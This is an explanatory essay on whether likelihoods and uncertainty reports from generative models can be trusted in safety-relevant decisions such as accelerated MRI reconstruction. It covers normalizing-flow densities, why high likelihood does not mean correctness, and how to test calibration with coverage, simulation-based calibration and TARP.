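# Calibration and trustworthiness of likelihoods from generative models in safety-relevant judgements

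## What a generative model reports and what calibration means

A generative model learns a probability distribution over data, such as text, images or physical measurements, and can draw samples from it. Language models and image generators are familiar examples. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, points out that these models come with no guarantee of correctness by default, since they all work by sampling. Researchers still use them to infer things nobody has observed, and the models assign probabilities to these inferences. Whether anyone can rely on those probabilities depends on their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases.

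A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records the spatial frequencies of an image line by line at a fixed rate, so the main way to shorten an examination is to record fewer lines. Many different images are then consistent with the recorded lines, and software has to supply the rest. In *A Conditional Normalizing Flow for Accelerated Multi-Coil MR Imaging*, Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2023) built a generative model that keeps the measured part of the image and generates only the part the scanner skipped. Small variations in content can change a diagnosis, so the radiologist needs to know whether a visible structure is present in the patient or is an artifact of the software.

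*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition in which neural networks reconstructed brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual data. Some networks drew vessels that did not exist. Others turned an abnormality into an ordinary-looking fold or vessel, and these images still scored high on the structural similarity index, a standard measure of agreement with a reference image. Each network returned a single image per scan, with no range of alternatives. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a network that sharpened a low-resolution computed tomography image made a similar error, drawing two loops of bowel where the patient had one. The mistake became clear only after careful comparison with the normal-resolution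 image, which a clinic that has shortened the scan does not have.

### Samples and likelihoods

A generative model can give the radiologist two things. It can draw many completed images for the same measurements, and the differences among them form the sampling spread. Wen and colleagues suggest computing the standard deviation at every pixel, which produces a map of where the samples agree and where they diverge. The model may also report a likelihood, the probability or probability density that it assigns to a given item. (Statisticians use the same word for the probability of data given a parameter, a different quantity that appears below under its full description.)

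Some models supply only samples. *A Method to Model Conditional Distributions with Normalizing Flows* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2019) classes generative adversarial networks as implicit models because they learn to produce data without explicitly defining a distribution. Dobriban notes that the operators of the most powerful closed commercial systems also limit access, letting users see the output but only sometimes its probability.

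For text, the likelihood is a probability. A language model has a finite vocabulary of tokens (short groups of letters), so every sequence of a given length has a probability between 0 and 1. Pixel intensities and physical parameters vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero. A model of continuous data therefore assigns a density, which is probability per unit of volume. Multiplying the density by the size of a small region, or integrating it over a large one, gives a probability. Densities can exceed 1, and they change when the units change.

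### How a normalizing flow computes a density

A normalizing flow is a generative model built from invertible steps, so that anyone who has the model can compute the density of any item exactly. Let f be the function that carries a data item x to a point z = f(x) in a space where the distribution is simple, usually a bell curve in many dimensions with density p_Z. Then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det df/dx|

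Here df/dx is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks a small volume around x. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains the second term through conservation of probability mass. A small neighbourhood holds the same probability before and after the mapping, so if the mapping spreads it over a larger volume, the density there must fall.

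For example, suppose x is a length in centimetres that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The function f(x) = 10x turns this into a standard bell curve, whose density we call p_Z. The derivative of f is 10, so log p(x) = log p_Z(10x) + log 10. At zero, the standard curve has density 0.399, so x has density 3.99 per centimetre. The probability that x lies within 0.01 cm of zero is about 3.99 × 0.02, or 8%. If we measure the same length in millimetres, the density at zero is 0.399 per millimetre and the interval is 0.2 mm wide, so the probability is still about 8%.

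The effect of units on a log-density grows with the number of dimensions. An image of 320 by 320 grey values has 102,400 dimensions, so multiplying its brightness scale by ten lowers its log-density by 102,400 × log 10, or roughly 236,000. A log-density on its own therefore means very little. Comparing two items under one model is safer, because a uniform change of units shifts both log-densities by the same amount. However, a nonlinear rescaling of the data changes the volume term differently for each item and can reverse their order.

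Practical flows chain many simple steps. The determinants of the steps multiply, so their logarithms add. A popular step, the affine coupling layer, splits the data into two parts and scales and shifts one part by amounts that a neural network computes from the other. Undoing the step requires only subtracting the shift and dividing by the scale, and its log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. Training adjusts the networks to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training examples, which is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from that of the data. The formula gives the exact density under the model, but the model may still describe real scans poorly.

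Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each element of a sequence from the ones before it. The product of these conditional probabilities is the exact probability the model assigns to the whole sequence. A diffusion model generates data by removing noise step by step. Its training objective can provide a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Another method treats the noise removal as a continuous flow and integrates the change in density along its path, which gives a value subject to numerical error.

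### Input likelihood and posterior

All the formulas so far concern p(x), which describes how an item compares with everything else the model might have produced. The radiologist's question is about something else. She has an observation, the measured part of the scan, and wants the distribution of the hidden content (the unmeasured part, or the presence of a lesion in it) given that observation. This distribution is the posterior, p(hidden | observed), and Bayes' rule connects it with the other quantities:

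p(hidden | observed) = p(observed | hidden) × p(hidden) / p(observed)

The prior, p(hidden), is how common each possibility is before anyone looks at the scan. p(observed | hidden) is the probability of the observation given the hidden content. It comes from the forward model, which describes how hidden content produces what the instrument records. The denominator, p(observed), is the likelihood that a generative model of scans would assign to this scan. It is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect how they rank.

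Some invented figures show how much a scan's likelihood can differ from the posterior probability of a lesion. Of 1,000 patients, 900 have scans with a common pattern, and 300 of these patients have a lesion in the unmeasured part. The other 100 have scans with a rare pattern, and one of them has a lesion. A perfect model of the scans assigns the common pattern a likelihood of 0.9 and the rare one 0.1. But the posterior probability of a lesion is one in three for the common pattern and one in a hundred for the rare one, so the doctor is less certain whether a patient has a lesion when the scan has the higher likelihood.

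A related slip is to rate a completed image by its own p(x). A model trained mostly on healthy anatomy could easily assign a higher likelihood to a brain from which the software has smoothed away an abnormality than to the patient's true brain. (High density is an odd guide in any case, because the typical set, the region where nearly all samples of a distribution fall, need not contain its point of highest density.)

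In a conditional flow, the function f takes the observation as a second input, so the same change-of-variables formula gives log p(hidden | observed) directly. Wen and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of fully sampled images and artificially thinned measurements, with 17,286 training images for knees. To produce one posterior sample, the model draws a random point from the simple distribution, passes it through the flow together with the measurements, removes anything that overlaps with the measured part, and adds the measured data back. Every sample therefore matches the recorded data exactly, including any noise, so Wen and colleagues recommend the procedure for low-noise scans.

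A generative model outputs its own approximation to the posterior. Dobriban warns that its probabilities do not by default correspond to any "true" probabilities, and that we should not expect a full match for outputs as complex as text or images. Calibration is a weaker requirement, and people can check it.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, define a forecasting method as calibrated if events declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p. For example, it rains on half of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, but calibration doesn't determine whether it rains on any particular day.

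For a continuous quantity, such as the brightness of a pixel, the usual report is a credible region, a set of values to which the model assigns a stated probability. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model's samples, for example, is a 90% region. Coverage is the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the region. A model whose 90% regions contain the truth in only 70% of cases is overconfident, and one whose 90% regions contain it in 98% is conservative. In medicine, an overconfident model can lead a doctor to accept an artifact of the software as a real structure, while a conservative one sends patients back for scans they did not need.

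Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose 2% of scans hide a lesion, and a model reports a 2% chance of a lesion for every patient. Its reports are perfectly calibrated but don't help in deciding whom to scan again. They lack sharpness, which is how narrow the stated uncertainty is, regardless of whether it is calibrated.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery made the same point in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), using a simulation with 10,000 rounds. Each round, the simulation draws a number μ from a standard bell curve, then the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. We can think of μ as the current state of the atmosphere. The ideal forecaster sees μ and states the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both passed the standard histogram check for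 calibration. The table gives the width and coverage of their 90% regions, calculated directly from the set-up, and adds two forecasters who see μ but misjudge the spread.

| Forecaster | Stated mean and variance | Width of 90% region | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | μ and 1 | 3.3 | 90% | calibrated and sharp |
| Climatological | 0 and 2 | 4.7 | 90% | calibrated, less sharp |
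| Halves the standard deviation | μ and 0.25 | 1.6 | 59% | overconfident |
| Doubles the standard deviation | μ and 4 | 6.6 | 99.9% | conservative |

The climatological forecaster's 90% is an average over very different situations. When μ is 0, the fixed region contains the outcome 98% of the time; when μ is 2, it does so only 63% of the time. Similarly, a model could be calibrated over all of a hospital's patients, but its regions could contain the outcome much less often than stated for one group of them. Gneiting and colleagues give another example, which they credit to Hamill. A master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students, two of whom misplace the centre of the distribution while the third overstates its spread. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors offset one another, so the departure from calibration never exceeds about 0.003.

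They recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a forecaster can be sharp by being overconfident, as the sharpest of the four forecasters is in the third row of the table. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states that among autocalibrated forecasts, the sharpest has the lowest expected loss. Forecasts are autocalibrated if, whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes in those cases follow it.

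Gneiting and colleagues also observe that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. By itself, the MRI model's pixel-wise map measures sharpness, because anyone can compute it without a true image. Wen and colleagues present the map as showing which pixels are more trustworthy, but checking whether a narrow spread deserves trust requires comparing the samples with fully sampled scans from many patients.

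### Two sources of uncertainty

*Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models (2026)* lists several sources of uncertainty in accelerated scans, including missing frequency lines, measurement noise, a mismatch between the assumed and real imaging process, and imperfect prior assumptions. Improving the model cannot remove the uncertainty caused by missing lines and noise, because the scan did not capture the information, so only a longer or better scan helps. A mismatch, a bad prior, or a network trained on too few examples is a fault of the model, and better training or a more accurate description of the scanner can reduce the resulting uncertainty without changing the scan.

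In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study the feasible set for a given measurement, which contains every realistic image that could have produced it within the noise. If two images in the set differ by a lesion, one cannot tell from the measurement whether the lesion exists. They prove that a method whose images are realistic and consistent with the measurements cannot insert a false detail larger than a bound computable from the forward model and the set of realistic images. They also prove that such a method will insert small false details if its outputs for one measurement lie too close together, so its samples must vary enough to reflect the missing data. These are worst-case bounds and do not give the probability of each feasible image, which still requires a posterior. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) also accepts that false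 structures may not be entirely avoidable, and suggests giving readers uncertainty maps alongside the images.

Sampling spread reflects the first source as the model has learned it, and may not reflect the model's own faults. For example, the forecaster in the table who halves the standard deviation reports 0.5, but the outcome's actual standard deviation given μ is 1. Drawing a million samples from the stated distribution would only confirm the 0.5. Iagaru and colleagues raise the same concern about pixel-wise variance from diffusion models, which may be miscalibrated and make the model look confident in a false detail if the samples stray from the distribution of real images.

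The literature often labels the two sources "aleatoric" (due to chance) and "epistemic" (due to lack of knowledge), but authors divide them differently. Dobriban's example of epistemic uncertainty is a request to write about "an economist" without saying which one, where the input lacks information that a follow-up question would supply. He treats the shortcomings of the trained model separately. He adds that what counts as aleatoric often depends on what one chooses not to predict. The missing lines of an MRI scan fit either label, because they are fixed facts about the patient that a longer examination would reveal but that the radiologist cannot know from the short scan alone.

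## Why a high likelihood does not mean a correct answer

Even if a generative model's density matched the true distribution exactly, a high likelihood would not show that an item is correct, or even typical. This is partly because density values depend on the choice of coordinates, and partly because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

### Changing the coordinates changes the ranking

A workshop cuts square tiles whose side length x, in metres, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The density of x is 1 throughout this range, so tiles with sides of 0.1 and 0.9 rank equally. The ranking changes if we measure the same tiles by their area, y = x². By the change-of-variables formula, the density of y is 1/(2x), which is 5 for the small tile and 0.56 for the large one, a ratio of nine.

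The probabilities are the same in both records, as they were with centimetres and millimetres. But squaring moves the values for small tiles closer together and those for large tiles further apart. The 1% of tiles with sides within 0.005 of 0.9 cover a range of areas nine times as wide as the 1% with sides within 0.005 of 0.1.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) built a general argument on this effect in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They challenge a common method of anomaly detection, which fits a density to the data, sets a threshold so that, for example, 95% of the probability lies above it, and flags whatever falls below. They assume that the density is perfect. They then propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the verdict on an object should stay the same under any continuous, invertible re-encoding. Such a re-encoding loses no information, and whether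 a tile is defective doesn't depend on how the workshop records its size. Classifiers can satisfy this principle, because a rule for x can be applied to y by first converting y back to x.

Whether an item's density passes a threshold depends on how the item is encoded. Under mild conditions, replacing each coordinate by its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it turns any distribution into a uniform one on a cube. Every point then has density 1, so no threshold can tell two items apart. Other encodings can produce the ranking given by any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. If p(x) is the original density, stretching the last coordinate around each point by the factor p(x)/s(x) divides the density by that factor, so the new density is s(x). If s is large where p is small, the ranking reverses, although only one coordinate has changed.

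Le Lan and Dinh prove that it does not help either to use coordinates in which the data follow a standard bell curve, as they do in the inner space of a well-trained normalizing flow. For any two points in two or more dimensions, there is a continuous, invertible map that swaps their densities without changing the overall distribution. Two flows could therefore both turn the same scans into a perfect bell curve, while one places a particular scan near the centre and the other far out.

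Their most concrete example is an image of 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are close to black, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 10. About one in 1,000 is white, with values between 255 and 256, and about one in 10,000 is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the near-black pixels are spread over a cube with a volume of 1,000, while the white ones fill a volume of 1, so both have a density of about 0.001. Only the grey pixels, at 0.0001, fall below the threshold. (The paper prints the weight of the white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the densities it gives require 1/1001.) The method does flag the rarest pixels, but it rates the white ones as no more unusual than the near-black background.

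### What one can reply

Le Lan and Dinh's result rules out a guarantee that density will detect anomalies, but density in ordinary pixel coordinates may still work for a particular task. They concede that people rarely design input features to mislead a density, though they point out that cameras, image processing and downsampling transform images in ways that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. Their argument also assumes that the true density is positive everywhere. If normal and abnormal items never overlapped, a perfect model would give the abnormal ones zero density in every coordinate system. A concurrent paper assumes that there is no overlap and attributes the observed failures to estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh answer that any Gaussian noise on the images, however slight, makes the two groups overlap.

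A practical reply is to choose coordinates that are meaningful for the task and justify the choice. This also means choosing a background for comparison, because a density is a ratio against a background that is uniform in the chosen coordinates. The colleague who ranks tiles by the density of their area is implicitly comparing them with a supply in which all areas are equally common.

The ratio of the workshop's density to a background density is the same whether tiles are measured by side length or by area. If all areas are equally common in the background supply, its density for side length x is 2x and the workshop's is 1, so the ratio is 1/(2x), or 5 at a side of 0.1. For the same tile's area, the workshop's density is 5 and the background's is 1, so the ratio is also 5. The stretch factor appears in both densities and cancels. The drawback, as Le Lan and Dinh say, is that someone has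 to specify the background, which means guessing how anomalies are distributed.

The same cancellation keeps the posterior probability of a lesion unchanged when the scan is re-encoded, because re-encoding changes the density of the observation by the same factor whether or not a lesion is present. A posterior density over a continuous hidden quantity, however, depends on how that quantity is expressed. Suppose the posterior for the diameter of a round lesion has a median of 10 mm, and the natural logarithm of the diameter is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.3. The density over diameter peaks at 9.1 mm, but the density over volume peaks at the volume of a sphere 7.6 mm across. A clinic that treats lesions above 8 mm would treat this one if it used the first peak but not if it used the second. The median and the 5th and 95th percentiles (6.1 and 16.4 mm) are the same either way.

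### Samples almost never come from the densest point

In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be wildly unrepresentative even when everyone agrees on the coordinates. Take a standard Gaussian (a bell curve) in d = 1,000 dimensions, where each coordinate independently has mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density at a point x is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. At the origin the last term is zero and the log-density is −919 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). For a random sample each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² is about 1,000 and the log-density about −1,419. The origin scores 500 nats above a typical sample, which makes its density higher by a factor of roughly 10²¹⁷. The samples' own log-densities have a standard deviation of only 22 nats.

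Samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, while the density falls as exp(−r²/2). Their product peaks at r = √999, or about 31.6, and almost all samples lie within 2 units of that distance. The probability of drawing a point less than half that distance from the origin is below 10⁻¹³⁸.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take the formal definition of the typical set from information theory. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. A sequence of N items is typical, with tolerance ε, if

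|−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H| ≤ ε

For one item from the standard Gaussian, the condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius √d. With d = 1,000 and ε = 50, the shell runs from radius 30.0 to 33.2 and holds about 97% of the samples, while the origin lies far outside it. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density even though samples almost never resemble it.

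A log-density can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low, which is one proposed explanation for why unfamiliar images sometimes receive higher likelihoods than a model's training data. However, a point can be in the typical set and still be very unlike a real sample. Under a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, a point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other coordinates are zero has almost exactly the average log-density, but a value 31.6 standard deviations from the mean would never occur in practice. The typical set also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it is defined using log-densities.

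### The most likely output can be useless

The Gaussian is a toy example, but Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the regions where real image generators assign the highest probability density. Their sampler runs the usual random denoising down to a chosen noise level and then switches to a deterministic path. For Gaussian data, this path leads almost exactly to the most probable clean image given the noisy one, and for photographs it approximates that image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they compared the sampler's output with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and its output had the higher density in every comparison.

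The resulting pictures were poor. Switching produced blank images at a high noise level, cartoon-like drawings at a moderate level, and blurry photographs at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. Researchers usually report image likelihoods as a negative logarithm in bits per dimension, so lower values mean more likely images. Values can be negative because densities can exceed 1. For a model of faces, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 and the high-density samples averaged −4.01. Each image has 196,608 dimensions, so the gap is nearly a million bits. For a model of churches, the averages were 0.77 and −1.15.

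Karczewski and colleagues then applied seven levels of blur, from none to very strong, to test photographs of faces, with 192 images at each level. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, the likelihood estimate had a 97% correlation with the size of the compressed image file, with smaller files receiving higher likelihoods. The researchers suggest that the likelihood reflects how many ways an image can vary locally. Probability is spread over many more near neighbours for a textured image than for a smooth one. Including blurred images widens the range of both likelihood and file size, so the correlation may well be lower among sharp photographs alone.

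Their experiments cannot fully separate this effect from faults in the networks, which were not trained on any examples from the regions where the cartoons lie. But the pattern also appears among ordinary samples. In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) report that within the typical range, images with higher density are smoother and have less texture, while images with extremely low density are broken. In a larger generator trained on ImageNet, a broad collection of labelled photographs, the correlation between low density and file size peaked at 84%, at an intermediate noise level. They used the finding to build a tool that lets a user choose how dense, and so how smooth, a generated image should be.

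This work also shows that image likelihoods can vary far more than the thin-shell picture predicts. Samples from a Gaussian with 196,608 dimensions would differ in likelihood by about 0.002 bits per dimension. The ordinary face samples differed by 0.41, over a hundred times as much. In the 2025 experiments, the likelihoods of images labelled "fox" and "whistle" had clearly different distributions. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the log-probability of images directly. They state on the paper's web page that both probability and local dimensionality vary significantly with image content. A scan's likelihood may therefore depend mostly on how much detail it contains.

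This is another reason for the radiologist not to rate a completed image by its likelihood. The most likely of several reconstructions would tend to be smoother, whatever anatomy the model had trained on, so it could lack fine detail such as a small lesion. The experiments used photographs, so the size of the effect in medical scans is unknown.

A language model assigns each output a probability that doesn't depend on units, but its most likely output can also be useless. Suppose a translation model perfectly matches data in which one translation in 200 is blank by mistake. If a sentence has 1,000 equally common acceptable translations, the model gives each a probability of about 0.1% and the blank output 0.5%. The blank is the single most likely output, although it turns up only about once in 200 draws.

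Something like this happened in the translation systems of the late 2010s. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) studied a model that translated English into German. Such systems normally use beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only the few most probable partial versions at each step, so it may miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote an exact search, which always finds it. Each added word lowers the probability of a sequence, so their program could discard a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete one found so far.

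In a test of a translation model on 2,169 sentences, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. Exact search, which always finds the most probable output, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with a human translation. Beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3. It missed the most probable output for 57.7% of sentences, and its translations were usable because of these misses. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable output was almost always empty. A larger model did better, but its most probable output was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

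When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many outputs were not much longer than the minimum. They concluded that the model was generally biased towards short outputs. Exact search restricted to the length of the human translation gave a BLEU score of 37.9, slightly above the 37.0 of beam search on the same subset of sentences. Likelihood was thus a reasonable guide to quality among translations of the right length, but very poor for comparing translations of different lengths.

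*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately makes a model less confident in the correct token. It lowers the probability of each token in the human translation by about five percentage points. If that takes each token from 85% to 80%, a 30-token translation becomes six times less probable. The empty translation is a single end marker, so its probability falls only once. Without this reduction, the human translation would generally have outscored the empty one. The 51.8% therefore reflects one generation of small, specialised models and how people trained them, and is weak evidence about the language models of 2026, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any model that multiplies probabilities along a sequence.

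### Average likelihood, good samples and good uncertainty are separate properties

Developers often compare generative models by their average log-likelihood on held-out data. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2016) observes that likelihood does not track image quality. Suppose a model draws from an ideal model 1% of the time and produces pure noise the other 99%. Its density at any image is at least a hundredth of the ideal model's, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. Log-likelihoods of image models commonly differ by hundreds of nats, so nobody would notice this loss in a table of results.

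A model can just as easily produce excellent samples but assign almost no density to new images. An example is a program that stores its training images and replays them with a little noise added.

Calibration can fail with little change in the likelihood or the samples. Suppose a model describes 102,400 independent pixels correctly, except that it halves the standard deviation of the one pixel that would reveal a lesion. Coverage at that pixel drops from 90% to 59%, as in the table of forecasters above. The average log-likelihood drops by only 0.8 nats, while in a Gaussian of this size the log-likelihood varies by about 226 nats from one image to the next. The samples look the same. A good average log-likelihood for whole images is therefore very weak evidence that the model's uncertainty is right in the small part that matters for the diagnosis.

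Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, found that a model with a higher average likelihood can also be worse at separating the kind of images it was trained on from other images. They trained four models on images of clothing and measured how well the likelihood separated new clothing images from handwritten digits, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A plain Gaussian had an average log-likelihood of 294 and scored 0.87, while the most elaborate flow had an average of 1,906 and scored 0.5. These results come from a single pair of datasets. On a second pair, photographs against house numbers, all three models they trained separated the images perfectly, whatever their average likelihood.

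### Which quantity to use

Most of these errors come from answering a question with a quantity suited to a different one. The table lists common questions and the quantity to use for each.

| Question | Quantity | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models fits new data better? | Average log-density | The same held-out data in the same coordinates for both models |
| Does this item fit source A better than source B? | Ratio of two densities | An explicit model of each source |
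| Is a lesion present, or is a value above a limit? | Posterior probability | A prior suited to the patients, and a limit fixed in advance |
| What could the hidden content look like? | Set of posterior samples | Enough samples to show the rarer possibilities |

People easily mistake a likelihood ratio for a posterior probability. If a scan is 20 times as probable with a lesion as without one, and 2% of similar patients have a lesion, the posterior odds of a lesion are 20 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.41, which is a probability of 29%.

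Counting how many samples show the feature also gives an estimate of its posterior probability. If 12 of 200 completed images contain a lesion, the model's probability of a lesion is about 6%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Estimating the probability of a rare feature takes far more samples. If the model gives a lesion a probability of one in 1,000, a set of 200 images will contain no lesions about 82% of the time, so finding none in the set does not rule out a lesion.

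## How to test whether reported uncertainty is calibrated

Checking a model's calibration takes cases in which somebody knows the hidden content. A hospital can take fully sampled scans, remove most of the lines and have the model supply them again. Where no such records exist, researchers simulate them. Either way, the test repeats four steps:

1. Fix the hidden content of one case, from a record or by drawing it from the prior. This is the truth.
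2. Produce the observation from it, by thinning the scan or running the forward model.
3. Give the model only the observation, and collect its samples or its 90% credible region.
4. Record whether the region contains the truth.

The share of test cases in which a reported interval contains the true value is an estimate of the interval's coverage. Suppose that for every observation the true posterior of some quantity is a standard bell curve, but the model reports a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1. Its 90% interval runs from −1.15 to 1.15 (1.645 × 0.7 on either side of zero). A standard bell curve has only 75% of its probability in that range, so the interval will contain the true value in about 75% of test cases. The model's 50% intervals will contain it in 36% of cases and its 99% intervals in 93%. The 99% intervals matter most for a safety decision, because the true value falls outside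 them seven times as often as it should.

A single case is almost no evidence of whether reported uncertainty is calibrated. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an unknown number μ has a standard normal prior and an instrument measures it with noise of variance 1. The true value is 0 and the instrument reads 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and variance 0.5 (the paper prints 0.5 as the standard deviation), so its 80% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and misses the true value. A faulty program that sets both the prior and noise variances to 10 reports the same mean with a variance of 5. Its 80% interval runs from −1.8 to 3.9 and contains the true value, so the faulty program looks better here.

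The first step draws a new truth for each case because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior. In the example, the correct 90% interval contains the truth 98% of the time when μ is 0, but only 63% of the time when μ is 2. Someone who tested only with μ = 2 would reject a perfect model, even after repeating the test many times.

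### Coverage of the densest region

Many regions hold 90% of a posterior's probability. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) use the smallest, the highest-density region, which contains every value whose density exceeds some threshold. They define expected coverage as the share of test cases in which this region contains the true value.

The tester can compute this coverage without constructing the region. For each test case, the tester evaluates the model's log-density at the true value and at each posterior sample, then counts the samples with a higher density than the true value. If 93% of the samples have a higher density, the true value lies outside the 90% region but inside the 95% region. A single pass through the test cases therefore gives the coverage at every level. For a calibrated model, plotting coverage against the stated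 level should give a diagonal line.

The method requires a density, which takes little compute to evaluate with a normalizing flow but a lot with a diffusion model. The region also depends on the choice of coordinates, because densities do, but a correct posterior reaches the stated coverage in any coordinates.

Hermans and colleagues prefer coverage to measures of the distance between the model's posterior and the true one, because a distance does not show whether the model is overconfident or conservative. In their example, a classifier scores 0.7 at distinguishing samples of the true posterior from those of an overconfident model, and also scores 0.7 when the model is conservative. They argue that the overconfident model is worse for science because it wrongly excludes plausible values.

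Checking coverage at only one level can be misleading. For example, a model might report a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.39, centred one unit too high, when the true distribution is a standard normal. Its 90% regions contain the truth 90% of the time because the two errors offset each other, but its 50% regions contain the truth only 45% of the time. Even measuring coverage at every level does not reveal which parameter is wrong, or whether the model's values are too high or too low.

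### Ranking the truth among the samples

Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues introduced in its current form, tests calibration for one quantity at a time. Suppose the model returns 99 samples for each observation. The rank of the true value is the number of samples below it, from 0 to 99. If the model's posterior is correct, the true value and the 99 samples are 100 draws from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. Over many cases, a histogram of the ranks should be flat.

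| Shape of the histogram | Where the truth falls | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Equally often at every rank | None that this test can detect |
| U-shaped | Too often below or above nearly all samples | Posterior too narrow: overconfident |
| Humped | Too often in the middle of the samples | Posterior too wide: conservative |
| Rising to the right | Too often above most samples | Samples too low |
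| Falling to the right | Too often below most samples | Samples too high |
| Spikes at both ends only | At the extremes, with the middle flat | Successive samples too similar to one another |

The model that reports a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1 produces a U-shaped histogram. With ten bins, each outer bin receives 18% of the cases instead of 10%, and the two middle bins receive 7% each. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 cases per bin, or 200 here. They also recommend a band showing where each bin's count would fall 99% of the time if the model were calibrated, which here is between 10 and 32 cases. The outer bins would average 37, so the fault would usually be visible.

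Simulation-based calibration needs only samples, but the samples must be nearly independent, and the inference must be run many times. A flow draws its samples in milliseconds. Methods that need a long random search for each observation are far slower. In one example in *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide to inferring parameters from simulations, 200 such runs took about seven hours.

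The usual form of this test ranks each parameter separately, so it ignores how the parameters depend on each other. Suppose the brightness of two neighbouring pixels has a posterior correlation of 0.9, and a model gets each pixel's distribution exactly right but treats the pixels as independent. Both rank histograms will be flat, but the model's 90% interval for the sum of the two pixels will contain the truth only 77% of the time. A radiologist who looks at a patch of tissue is relying on something like that sum.

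The theorem behind the test holds for any single number computed from the hidden content, so the tester can rank the quantity that the decision depends on, such as the volume of a lesion or the mean brightness of a region. If the quantity takes only a few values, such as a count of lesions, many samples will tie with the truth. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) handles this by choosing the truth's position at random among the ties.

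### Distances to random points

TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points) checks all the parameters together without needing a density. *Starobinsky in Stereo* (2025), a cosmology paper, describes the algorithm. For each test case, the program draws a random reference point from the prior and measures its distance to the true parameter values. It then computes the share of the model's samples that are closer to the reference point than the true values are. If the posterior is correct, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, for the same reason that the ranks are uniform.

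The program draws a ball centred on the reference point, with the truth on its edge. It compares the probability the model gives to that ball with how often truths fall inside balls of that probability. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) note in *Coverage is not enough* that a model would have the correct posterior if it passed for every possible reference point with unlimited cases. Real tests use a limited number of points, so passing them is weaker evidence that the posterior is correct.

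The result also depends on how the tester measures distance. If one parameter ranges over hundreds and another between 0 and 1, the distance depends almost entirely on the first, so the tester has to rescale them. Rescaling does not solve the problem for images, because a distance summed over 102,400 pixels hardly changes when the model misjudges the few that would show a lesion.

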